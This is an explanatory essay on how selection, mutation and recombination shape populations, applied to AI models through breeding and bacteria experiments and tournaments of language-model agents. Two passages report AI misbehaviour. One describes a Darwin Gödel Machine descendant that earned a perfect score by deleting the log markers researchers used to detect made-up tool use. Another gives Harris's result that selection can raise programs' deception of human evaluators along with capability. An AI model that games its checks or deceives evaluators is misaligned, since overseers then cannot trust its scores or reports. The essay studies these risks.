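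If nobody has the new behaviour at the start, the population cannot adapt, because selection can only spread behaviours that exist. Lo and Zhao note that mutation could introduce the missing behaviour, but they leave mutation out of their model. If the only alternative to 0.5 were 0.9, then by the same formulas selection would take the population to 0.9 and keep it there, losing about 0.044 in growth per generation.

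In AI, this mechanism corresponds to selection among existing models or agents. Suppose customers who wanted translation now want programming. The market will adjust quickly if a good programming model already has a 1% share, more slowly if it has only a handful of users, and not at all if no such model exists.

### Learning and search

Theorem 1 is a benchmark for two faster mechanisms. In the first, which Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian, individuals learn during their lives and pass on what they learned. Each generation, the badly adapted lineage closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. If that fraction is a tenth, a lineage that starts at 0.5 when the best behaviour is 0.8 moves to 0.53, then 0.557. In the second, which they call agent-directed, each generation also produces several variants of itself, keeps the one closest to the best behaviour, and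 learns from there. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum that depends on how hard the problem is.

The table gives the average times from the 200,000 simulated histories. In these simulations, learning closes a tenth of the gap per generation, and variants can close up to half of it.

| What can change | Generations to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|
| Shares only | 145 |
| Shares, plus inherited learning | 22 |
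| Shares, plus learning and one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Shares, plus learning and ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Under the two faster mechanisms, the expected time stays below a fixed limit even when the adapted lineage is absent, because the other lineage can change. Extra variants help less and less. If no variant can close more than half the gap, even an unlimited number of them can at most halve it before learning begins.

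Both mechanisms assume that changes go in the right direction. The learning rule moves behaviour towards the new optimum by construction, and Lo and Zhao say that attempts in the search model vary in size but always go the right way, with an outside evaluator picking the best. Their theorems therefore give the speed of improvement when the right direction is built into the system or an outside evaluator can identify it. They do not establish that retraining a model on new data will make it better, and a developer who tries ten changes may find that all ten make the model worse.

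They do examine one way this can go wrong, in which learning and search aim at the wrong target. Suppose that the best behaviour is 0.8 but the evaluator rewards 0.75. The learning lineage then converges on 0.75 and stays there, and more variants only get it there sooner. If a lineage with the correct behaviour exists, selection will eventually favour it, but its advantage is only about 0.007 per generation. At that rate, it would take about 330 generations to grow tenfold relative to the other lineage. Lo and Zhao give a real example of a flawed test from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that rewrites its own coding agents. One descendant earned a perfect score by deleting the log markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use.

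### The replicator-mutator equation

To let new types appear, biologists add mutation to the replicator equation. Let *Q*ᵢⱼ be the fraction of copies of type *j* that turn out to be type *i*, and let *r*ⱼ be the rate at which type *j* makes copies. Then

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *Q*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ*p*ⱼ − *R**p*ᵢ

This is the replicator-mutator equation. If copying is exact, *Q*ᵢᵢ is 1, the other entries are 0, and the equation reduces to the replicator equation. If copying is inexact, a type with a share of zero can start to grow, because some copies of other types come out as that type. Suppose a market consists entirely of a type that copies itself at a rate of 0.10 a week, and one copy in a million comes out as a type that copies itself at 0.20 a week. The faster-copying type reaches half the market in about 138 weeks.

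Solving the equation still requires a list of every possible type and its growth rate. If the list is finite and the growth rates are fixed, the shares settle into a stable mixture under ordinary conditions. The best type on the list, rather than the best type present at the start, now sets the ceiling on growth, and new types stop making a difference once the good ones have appeared.

Harris shows that the mixture need not centre on the fittest type, using a model in which fitness falls away from its peak in a bell curve. Suppose two numbers describe each type, and there are two fitness peaks. One has a growth factor of 2 per generation but is only as wide as a typical copying error. The other has a growth factor of 1 and is ten times as wide. By his formula, a population on the tall peak multiplies by about 0.76 per generation, because copying errors move so many of its offspring off the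 peak, while one on the low peak multiplies by about 0.90. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments with viruses that support it.

Treating new types as copying errors fits AI poorly, because copies are exact and new models come from developers. Adding each new type at its release date is closer to what happens.

### A steady supply of new models

Suppose a new model arrives every 26 weeks, each grows 0.02 a week faster than the one before, and each enters with 1% of the market. After some years, the same pattern repeats with every release. Each model's share peaks at about 29% roughly 94 weeks after its release, then falls as later models overtake it. At each release, the average growth rate is about 0.07 a week below the newest model's, a gap equal to the improvement over three to four releases.

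The average growth rate trails the newest model's by a constant amount, so both rise at the same speed, 0.02 every 26 weeks or 0.04 a year. The supply of new models sets this pace. If each model entered with 0.1% of the market instead, the average would trail by nearly five releases but rise at the same speed. If releases came every 13 weeks, it would rise twice as fast. If they stopped, it would rise by about another 0.07 and then stay constant.

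Selection among the models determines how far the market lags behind its newest product, and the developers determine how fast both improve. Total progress depends on the size of the improvements as well as their number. If the first new model improved on its predecessor by 0.02, and each later model improved by half as much as the one before, an endless series of releases would add only 0.04 in total.

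Lock-in can keep new models from gaining share for a while. With the popularity bonus of 0.1 from the earlier example, a newcomer that enters at 1% against an incumbent with nearly the whole market loses share unless it is at least 0.098 better. The first four releases after the incumbent would fail, and the fifth, with an advantage of 0.10, would gain share. The market would then improve in jumps, if someone kept paying for models that few people used.

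### Programs that design their successors

The release-date example takes the improvements as given, whereas Harris models a case in which current AI systems design the next ones. The probability that a program designs a particular descendant depends only on how the program works. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and this allocation is the program's fitness. He arranges the programs as a tree that branches from a single root, and no program appears twice. He thinks a tree fits better than a fixed list of programs that mutate back and forth into one another, because a redesign can change nearly everything and is unlikely to recreate an earlier program. The list would also be enormous, since there are about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion possible programs of up to one terabyte.

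Fitness does not have to rise on such a tree. The simplest case is a tree without branches, in which each program designs exactly one successor. If every successor is a little worse than its parent, fitness can fall towards zero, and selection cannot prevent this because there is never a second program to choose. He admits that it seems counterintuitive for an AI to design a worse one, but points out that a temporary loss might be a necessary step towards a later gain.

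A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants design their own descendants. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which a program's line multiplies per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After two generations A's line is larger, by 3 to 2. After three, B's is larger, by 4 to 3, and from then on B's line doubles every generation while A's stays the same size. Someone who allocated computing power based on current performance would have picked A.

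He proves that a descendant's lineage exponent can never exceed its ancestor's. In one of his examples, the root has a fitness of 1 and each program has two kinds of successor, one better and one worse. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on, so fitness can approach 2 but never reach it. A line that takes even one downward step can no longer get arbitrarily close to 2, and all such lines dwindle to a negligible share of the population. The population keeps improving, but its gains shrink toward a limit, as they would in a series of model releases that each added half as much as the last.

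To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which only makes more copies of itself. He proves that if there is an upper limit on the fitness the tree can reach, average fitness then converges on that limit, and almost the whole population ends up close to it. In the earlier example of a tree without branches, fitness starts at 1 and falls by 10% at each redesign. If a tenth of each program's offspring are locked copies, the locked copies of the root keep a fitness of 1 while everything else shrinks, and they take over.

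A locked copy is a frozen model, so locking combines redesign with exact copying, as the market for AI models does. Redesign supplies new types, and exact copying keeps the good ones available while selection increases their share. A weaker condition, that each program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees a minimum rate of long-run growth but allows average fitness to keep oscillating. Locking guarantees less if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program may then be so successful that it outweighs all the earlier locked copies, even though most of its own offspring are useless.

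Fitness approaches the highest value on the tree, and the tree's contents depend on the root program and its descendants' design abilities. Locking doesn't add better programs to the tree, and it preserves whatever traits get programs more computing power. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness alongside real capability, and programs pass on the two traits independently, then locking drives both to their highest reachable values. He suggests that objective tests might reduce the pressure towards deceiving people, although programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

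He calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs cannot communicate, merge their code or change their designs in response to competitors, so it leaves out the borrowing between companies that Boudry and Friederich thought was typical of AI.

### Adaptation without variation or selection

Gabora and Steel (2021) propose, more radically, that adaptation needs neither existing differences nor selection. In *An evolutionary process without variation and selection*, they define evolution as cumulative, adaptive change over time. They have in mind the earliest life and human culture, where individuals can pass on what they acquire. Each individual in their model is a self-sustaining network of reactions. Some ingredients are available from the start, and the network can make all the others from them. Each reaction is set off by an ingredient of either kind.

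The population begins with identical individuals. One of them encounters a new stimulus, such as a molecule or an idea, which triggers a reaction in its network and leads it to release a product. The product benefits that individual and the others who come across it. The product then triggers further reactions in one of the others, which lead to a second product, and so on. All the individuals change and none die out, so this is transformational change in Levins and Lewontin's sense. Gabora and Steel distinguish it from a stream wearing a rock smooth, because becoming smooth does not benefit the rock.

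Zachar, Máté and Számadó, in *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*, replied that the result is circular. They argue that the model was almost certain to show adaptation without variation and selection, because it includes only beneficial changes and its definition of evolution omits both. They compare the process to an infection spreading through a population in which nobody recovers or dies. They reproduced the original results in their own simulation, but beneficial changes no longer accumulated once they added degradation and imperfect copying. They also say that a network exposed to truly random stimuli would be as adaptive as the rock.

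Gabora and Steel (2024), in *Cumulative, Adaptive, Open-ended Change through Self-Other Reorganization*, reply that they did not assume every change to be beneficial. Harmful elements can enter, they say, but are less likely to become a stable part of a self-sustaining network. They also object that the critics' simulation contains no such networks. This objection is fair, but they ran no comparable test with the networks included, and they acknowledge that the effects of inhibition, in which some elements block reactions, still need fuller study. The text of the 2021 paper also supports the critics, since it introduces the first product as one that confers an adaptive benefit.

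One of Gabora and Steel's examples is a therapy client who believes he is stupid. His therapist praises his problem-solving and laughs at his joke, and new beliefs gradually weaken the old one. He doesn't have to act out every possible response for her to choose from. But she knows which remarks are likely to help, so she sets the direction of the change.

Another of their examples is the training of a large language model, which adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Training produces new abilities without a population of competing models, so competition is not the only source of adaptation. Like the learning in Lo and Zhao's model, training has a direction because a measure of error determines which way the system moves. Training has to happen before the weights are frozen. After that, a model can't absorb a useful product into its weights the way individuals in Gabora and Steel's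 population absorb theirs into their networks. Agents built on a frozen model could still pass useful notes, prompts or tools to one another, and if they kept improving what they received, they would change as a group while every copy of the weights stayed the same.

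## Breeding and microbe experiments with and without new variation

Selection among a fixed set of types cannot go beyond the best type in the set. This limit is easy to prove mathematically, and plant breeders encountered it more than a century ago. The Danish biologist Wilhelm Johannsen published the classic experiment in 1903. *We still fail to account for Mendel's observations* describes how he grew self-fertilising bean plants and used bean weight as the trait. After enough generations of self-fertilisation, a plant's two copies of each gene are identical, and all its descendants have the same genes. Such a family is called a pure line, and a sack of ordinary beans is usually a mixture of several.

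In Johannsen's experiments, selecting heavy beans from a mixture made the next crop heavier, but selecting them within one pure line made no difference. Suppose a sack holds equal numbers of beans from two pure lines, one averaging 400 milligrams and the other 600, with a standard deviation of 80 milligrams within each. A farmer who sows only beans above 600 milligrams sows almost nothing but the heavier line, so the average rises from 500 to nearly 600. If he sows only beans above 700 milligrams the next year, the average stays at about 600, because those beans were heavy from better soil or a better place in the pod, which their offspring don't inherit. *Digitalizing breeding in plants* draws from Johannsen's work the general rule that selection can eliminate variation but not create it.

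Selection can raise the average weight of beans from this sack to at most 600 milligrams, even though some weighed 750 from the start, because selection can only act on inherited differences. Similarly, if a host starts more copies of a frozen model after a lucky week, the new copies will not reproduce the luck.

Pure lines do change eventually. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that even completely homogeneous populations respond to selection after a delay, as mutations build up. Frozen weights don't have this delayed response because hosts copy them exactly.

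### A century of selection on maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began breeding maize for the oil and protein in its kernels, selecting one line for higher levels and another for lower levels of each. By 2005, breeders had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein, according to *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007).

The starting plants had about 5% oil, according to a textbook from Macmillan. The high-oil line eventually passed 20%, and oil in the low line fell so close to zero that nobody could measure it accurately. Both lines ended outside the range of the starting plants. *The Effects of Selection* (1915) reported that up to 17 years of selection had also raised protein from 10.9% to 14.83% in one line and lowered it to 7.71% in the other. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* confirms that the breeders had brought in no outside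 plants.

The maize surpassed its best starting plants because crossing combines genes from two plants instead of copying one plant whole. Each parent passes on one of its two copies of each gene, so two plants with different favourable genes can produce offspring that have both.

Suppose 50 genes affect oil, each plant has two copies of each gene, and each favourable copy adds 0.2 percentage points of oil. If a quarter of the copies in the starting population are favourable, the average plant has 25 favourable copies out of 100, which gives 5% oil. The best of a thousand plants would have about 39, or nearly 8% oil. A plant with all 100 would have 20% oil, but the chance of finding one is about 1 in 10 to the power of 60. If plants passed on all their genes unchanged, selection would stop at about 8%. When breeding shuffles the genes, selection can make the favourable copies more common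 in every generation, and once 90% of the copies are favourable, about one plant in 38,000 has all 100.

Neander's argument about mutation also applies to recombination. Selection makes the parts common, so a combination that was rare becomes likely. There is still a ceiling, at 20%, because recombination cannot produce a version of a gene that no plant had. But the best possible combination of genes sets that ceiling, and it may be far better than the best plant in the field.

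The invented figures are close to the real ones. Geneticists crossed the high and low oil lines at generation 70 and traced the difference to at least 50 regions of the genome, none of which contributed more than 2%, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*.

New mutations probably helped too, but it is hard to say how much. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* attributes the long response to many genes that already varied at the start, with others "perhaps" arising later by mutation. When breeders reversed selection at generation 48, the response was rapid, so plenty of variation remained, though this doesn't show where it came from. AGDAILY reports at least one likely new mutation in the low-protein line, a broken *NAC7* gene that keeps the plants green longer and seems to have arisen during the experiment. According to *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained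 response to selection*, new mutations best explain why variation lasted in flour beetles that responded to selection on pupal weight for 130 generations.

The low-oil and low-protein lines did stop responding to selection. Oil content cannot go below zero, however much new variation appears, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* presumes that the low-protein line is at the minimum a seed needs to survive.

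### Robertson's limit

Recombination can only rearrange the gene versions a population still has, and small populations lose some every generation because, by chance, no parent passes them on. In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how far selection can go before the starting variation runs out.

His formula uses the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the number of parents in an idealised population that would lose variation at the same speed. Each generation, chance removes a fraction 1/(2*N*ₑ) of the genetic variance. For a given strength of selection, the response is proportional to the variance that remains. If the first generation of selection changes the trait by *R*, the total change is

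*R* [1 + (1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ)) + (1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))² + …] = 2*N*ₑ*R*

Half of the total response to selection arrives within about 1.4*N*ₑ generations, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size. This estimate assumes that there are no new mutations and that each gene has a small effect. If some genes have large effects, selection uses up their variation faster and the total response is smaller. A breeder who keeps only the few best parents gets a larger response in the first generation (*R*) but a smaller *N*ₑ, so the population may improve faster at first but less in total.

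*An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* applies the limit to mice bred for longer shinbones. With only 14–16 breeding pairs per generation, the effective population size was 46, so the limit was around 90 times the initial response per generation. By Robertson's formula, the mice had used up only about a sixth of their potential response by generation 17, and their average shinbone length was still increasing steadily. In other selection experiments, mice stopped responding after 20–25 generations, possibly because natural selection opposed the breeders' selection.

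If the Illinois lines had an effective size of 46 and no mutations, the response to selection in generation 100 would be about a third of the first generation's. With an effective size of 10, it would be less than 1%. A line that still responds after a century must therefore have kept a fairly large effective size or acquired new mutations, or both.

### Bacteria that started with almost no variation

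Unlike Hopkins, Richard Lenski started with almost no variation. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, six from one strain and six from a nearly identical one. The strains differ by a mutation that has no effect on growth in his flasks but changes the colour of colonies on a test plate, so researchers can tell two competitors apart. The bacteria reproduce by splitting and don't shuffle genes every generation as maize does, so almost every later difference had to come from a new mutation.

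Each day the lab moves 1% of every population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold, about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations it freezes samples, which it can later thaw and compete against their descendants. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment resumed at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations, after three years in Texas. By late November the lab had frozen the 82,500-generation samples.

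Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations in 2013. Here *w* is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the ancestor's when the two compete, and *t* is the number of generations:

hyperbola: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)

power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

Both curves rise more slowly over time, but the hyperbola never exceeds 1.7007, while the power law passes that value at about generation 52,000 and keeps rising. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then ran more than 1,100 new competitions on nine of the populations to see which curve better predicted the gains up to generation 60,000.

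| | Generations 40,000–50,000 | Generations 50,000–60,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola's prediction | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Power law's prediction | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Measured gain | 2.4% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

All nine populations improved, and the hyperbola clearly failed to predict their gains. The power law's prediction was a little low, so the data show no sign of an upper limit, though a curve that levelled off at a much higher value might fit equally well. The power law predicts a fitness of only about 2.25 at a million generations, and Lenski and colleagues note that even after millions of generations, the predicted growth rates stay within the range that some bacteria can reach.

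The result could have depended on how the researchers measured fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show in a simulation that fitness per generation can keep rising after fitness per daily cycle has levelled off. In the real data they found the same long-term trend with both measures, although which of the twelve populations was fittest depended on the measure.

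The gains slowed partly because the supply of beneficial mutations shrank. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024), Couce, Limdi and colleagues disrupted every gene in the ancestor and in bacteria from generation 50,000. About the same fraction of the disruptions was harmful in both, but far fewer were beneficial in the evolved bacteria. Gains also slowed because a given mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fit, and because lineages with different beneficial mutations compete with one another.

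Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than normal, and these three were fitter than the other six at all three dates. The extra mutations helped, but progress increased by far less than a hundredfold, since a typical pair of the nine populations differed in fitness by only several per cent.

The clearest new trait appeared in a population that Lenski and colleagues had to leave out of the fitness test. The medium had always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat in these conditions. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to eat it, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), and the flask became visibly cloudier with cells. None of the founding bacteria could eat citrate, so selection among them could not have produced this ability. New variation made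 it possible but not certain, since the other eleven populations had the same citrate and as many generations but did not gain the ability.

A mutation can also spread without being beneficial. Alexa Morton, who managed Barrick's lab in Texas, found one red colony among about a hundred white ones in a population at generation 80,000. By generation 80,500 about half the colonies were red, and at 80,767 all 54 colonies were. The cause was an exact reversal of the colour mutation that separated the two founding strains. Since the reversal doesn't affect growth in the flask, it must have spread along with a beneficial mutation elsewhere in the genome. In Sober's terms, this was selection *of* red bacteria but not selection *for* redness.

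### Tagged yeast

In Lenski's flasks, a new mutation has to become fairly common before researchers notice it. Sasha Levy and colleagues solved this problem in 2015 by tagging about 500,000 yeast lineages, each with a different short stretch of DNA that the cells copy when they divide. The tags don't affect growth, and the lineages are otherwise meant to be genetically identical.

If all the cells grow at the same rate, the tags' shares should drift only by chance. When a cell acquires a beneficial mutation, its tag's share eventually starts to rise steadily. Unmutated lineages can be used with the replicator equation to measure the population's average growth rate. Their growth rate hasn't changed, so if they lose 1% of their share per generation, the population's average must be 1% per generation above theirs. Levy and colleagues found that mutations with small benefits spread first, in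 much the same way each time, and that rarer mutations with large benefits then overtook them.

Splitting one tagged pool among several identical flasks helps separate existing variation from new variation. If a tag becomes more common in every flask, the mutation probably arose before the split, and if it does so in only one flask, the mutation probably arose later. *Experimental Evolution of Yeast Reveals Trade-offs Between Early and Late Stationary Phase* describes a recent version with three flasks per condition, in which about 50 million cells, or roughly 100 per tag, pass to each new cycle. *Distinguishing mutants that resist drugs via different mechanisms by examining fitness tradeoffs* describes using the method to collect hundreds of drug-resistant lineages from a pool of about 300,000.

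A tag identifies a family, so it can't show which of several mutations in the family matters. Michael Desai's group therefore added new tags as the yeast evolved. The group saw less fit lineages overtake the leaders after a single strong mutation, according to *Meeting Report*, a summary of a 2018 conference. While new variation keeps arriving, today's most successful type may not be the ancestor of the most successful type later.

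### What counts as recombination in AI

The best existing type limits what selection can achieve only when each copy reproduces its type exactly, as when a server loads a model's frozen weights. Four frozen models are like four of Johannsen's pure bean lines, with no possibility of mutation.

Engineers can do something closer to maize breeding by merging models, which means combining the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. They can also distill a model, training a new one on its outputs. Both methods produce new weights, so they count as new variation even if every ability in the new model came from an old one. If somebody merged two models that score 158 and 160 and the result scored 163, the highest score available on the market would rise to 163.

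Merging models, like crossing plants, requires compatible parents. Simple averaging requires models with the same internal layout, and it usually works best when they were copies of one model before further training. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so a student can learn from a model with a different design. A student with one teacher is often smaller and cheaper to run, so it may gain share despite scoring lower. It then adds a new type without raising the highest score. A student with several teachers more closely resembles recombination.

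Merging models may not work as reliably as crossing maize did. The oil genes had similar effects in pure lines and in crosses, so their benefits largely added up, but averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one. If developers only merged and distilled existing models without training on anything new, I would expect gains to shrink as useful combinations ran out, much as Robertson's formula predicts for a closed herd.

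Models can also be combined without creating new weights. Suppose one frozen model completes 90% of programming tasks and 50% of translations, and another completes 60% and 90%. On an even mix of tasks, they score 70% and 75%, but a service that sends each request to the better model scores 90%. This doesn't break the ceiling, which assumes that each model's score stays fixed. Here each score rises because the model gets only the tasks it does well. But the service can do better than any model in it, so if a type is a whole system of models, a new way of combining them is a new type.

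Organisms are a poor guide to how fast new AI variants will arrive. In Lenski's flasks, mutations arise as the bacteria grow, whereas developers decide when to train a new model and which changes to try. The power law describes fitness gains from random mutation in a constant environment, and there is no particular reason to expect gains from successive training runs to follow it. They could slow sooner, or jump when someone finds a better design.

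## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Researchers who build populations of language-model agents can decide whether new variants appear, whereas plant breeders and microbiologists depend on the variation their organisms produce. Most of these researchers have started with a fixed list of competitors and let payoffs change how common each one is. A few have let a language model keep writing new competitors. An agent in these experiments is either a running model with its instructions or a strategy that a model wrote in advance.

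### Ranking a closed list

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses a model of evolution to rank game-playing programs, such as versions of the Go program AlphaGo. Ranking is hard when the programs' results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the model, all members of a population start with the same program. Very rarely, one member switches to another of the programs being ranked. Members then tend to copy whoever is doing better, until that program has taken over or disappeared. The method calculates the chance of each takeover from the programs' results against one another, then scores each program by the fraction of time the population would spend using it in the long run.

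Suppose programs X, Y and Z beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, and W loses to all three. If selection is strong, X, Y and Z each have an α-Rank score of one third and W scores almost nothing. Ranking programs by their average results would reward beating W by a wide margin, but this adds little to a program's α-Rank score because W soon disappears. Researchers call the rare switches between programs mutations, but they only lead to programs already on the list.

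### Tournaments between language models

Most tournaments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Cooperation can be the better choice if the same players expect to meet again.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*) started with populations of 24 agents containing two copies each of ten classic strategies and of models from OpenAI and Google. After each of five phases, they multiplied each strategy's number of agents by the square of the ratio of its average score to the mean, rounded to whole agents, and adjusted the total back to 24.

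In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so defecting was usually the better strategy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2% of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96% and had been eliminated by the third phase. Yet their average scores per move were close, at 2.207 for Gemini and 2.171 for GPT-4o mini. Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that Gemini only had to beat the average in each phase. The two scores may also reflect different opponents, since OpenAI's agents played only while cooperators were still common, and Gemini's later played mostly against other defectors.

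When the chance of ending was 25%, the population with these two models did not change. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperation and exploitation, but rounding may also explain it. Under their rule, a strategy with two agents gains a third only if its score is about 12% above the mean, and loses one only if its score is about 13% below, so smaller differences have no effect. They also ran each tournament only once. In another tournament, they put a player that moves at random back into the population after each phase and called this mutation, although that player had been on the list from the start.

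Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write complete strategies in advance. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which the researchers turned into computer code. Each of 12 agents had one of these attitudes and drew a strategy of that kind for every match. The researchers then ran the Moran model, in which successful agents were cloned more often and an attitude that died out could not return, until all 12 agents had the same attitude.

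If attitudes made no difference to success, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, which gives a baseline for detecting selection. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often populations became entirely aggressive under the standard prompt.

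| Model that wrote the strategies | Starting with 4 aggressive agents of 12 | Starting with 8 aggressive agents of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without selection | 33% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% |

Averaged equally over the three kinds of opponent, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.05 points a round and its cooperative ones 2.51, so an ordinary tournament would rank aggression last. But the aggressive strategies earned more against one another (1.81) than the cooperative ones earned against them (1.55). In a population with eight aggressive agents, these effects cancel, and by the reported payoffs all three attitudes earn about 1.94. Selection then has almost no effect, and the aggressive agents took over about as often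 as chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies lacked this advantage, earning only 1.00 against one another while its cooperative ones earned 1.89 against them.

The dynamics therefore added to the initial ranking by showing how an attitude's success depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Zúñiga Bolívar cautions that the results hold only for the one set of 75 strategies generated for each model and prompt.

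### Group size and the choice of winner

Group size can also change which model wins. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each had one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy those who earned more. Each generation, they also had a 0.25% chance of switching to another of the three models and the same chance of switching to the other instruction.

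In a game where players harvest a shared resource that can run out, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ended up with 84% of users when groups had 4 members. With 64 members, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most common model, at 47%. The players' total earnings, on a scale from the worst possible result to the best, fell from 91% in the small groups to 15% in the large ones, and the share of selfish users rose from 44% to 81%.

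In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the groups at six players and varied the population size instead. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a fixed probability. Five commercial models played 1,500 games in mixed pairs, and the researchers used the payoffs to calculate how long a population would spend with each model, with a method similar to α-Rank.

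Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid exactly 2 a round. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. All-Qwen groups reached the target in 2% of games and earned 10.9 units per agent, while all-Gemini groups always reached it and earned 20. Selection nevertheless favoured Qwen in a population of six. In a population of 30, it favoured Gemini when the risk was moderate or high and Qwen when the risk was low.

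A simplified case shows why the winner depends on population size. Suppose the risk of loss is 90%, and one Qwen agent skips its last contribution at a table with five Gemini agents, leaving the pool at 118, just short of the target. The Qwen agent holds 22 units and each Gemini agent holds 20, so after the risk of loss they average 2.2 and 2.0. If these six are the whole population, the Qwen agent does best. If a seventh agent, also Gemini, joins and tables are drawn at random, each Gemini agent avoids the Qwen agent in a sixth of its games and earns 20 each time. Its average rises to 5.0, while the Qwen agent's stays at 2.2. In the full calculation, the winner also changed at a population of seven or eight.

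The winner could also change when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the five candidates or weakened selection. A ranking from this method therefore applies only to the models compared and the conditions used, and adding a poor model may change which good one comes first. The researchers ran only ten games per condition, all of one kind, so which models won matters less than how the winner changed between conditions.

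### A market in which prompts mutate

Pilgrim and colleagues allowed new variants to arise. Each of their populations had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

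Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free. In the token market, each token an agent wrote cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free. An agent broke even at 80% accuracy in the accuracy market and at 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The average agent began at 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer. At that rate it would have lost more than 200 units a round in either market and gone bankrupt in about five rounds.

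When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers removed it and picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" for a new agent. The first 20 prompts were all rewrites of one short ancestor. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had information about how the market paid, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

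In a third, neutral condition without money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. They ran each condition ten times, and the table gives the averages.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, round 1 | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, round 25 | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 | 312 | 309 | 310 |
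| Tokens per answer, round 25 | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lineages left, of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

In the token market, accuracy collapsed even though the market neither penalized wrong answers nor rewarded right ones. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across the 1,751 agents that completed a task, and the correlation was nearly as strong within each condition. They are linked because the model tends to get long multiplications right when it writes out the steps. The market selected for short answers, so wrong answers became more common. One prompt from the final rounds began "You are a silent calculator". The average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, so the population had probably not stabilized.

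In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from the same one of the 20 initial prompts, which never happened in the neutral condition. The accuracy market looks closer to neutral, with 5.1 founding lineages against 6.7, but it replaced only about 19 agents per run compared with 50. With so few replacements, chance alone should have left more lineages than in the neutral condition.

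### Telling selection from mutation bias

Prompts could also change because of how the model rewrites them. If Claude tends to add advice about working carefully, that advice will accumulate in the prompts even when no market rewards it. Biologists call such a tendency mutation bias. Turritellid snails are a similar case, because their lineages often lost their drifting larval stage and rarely regained it.

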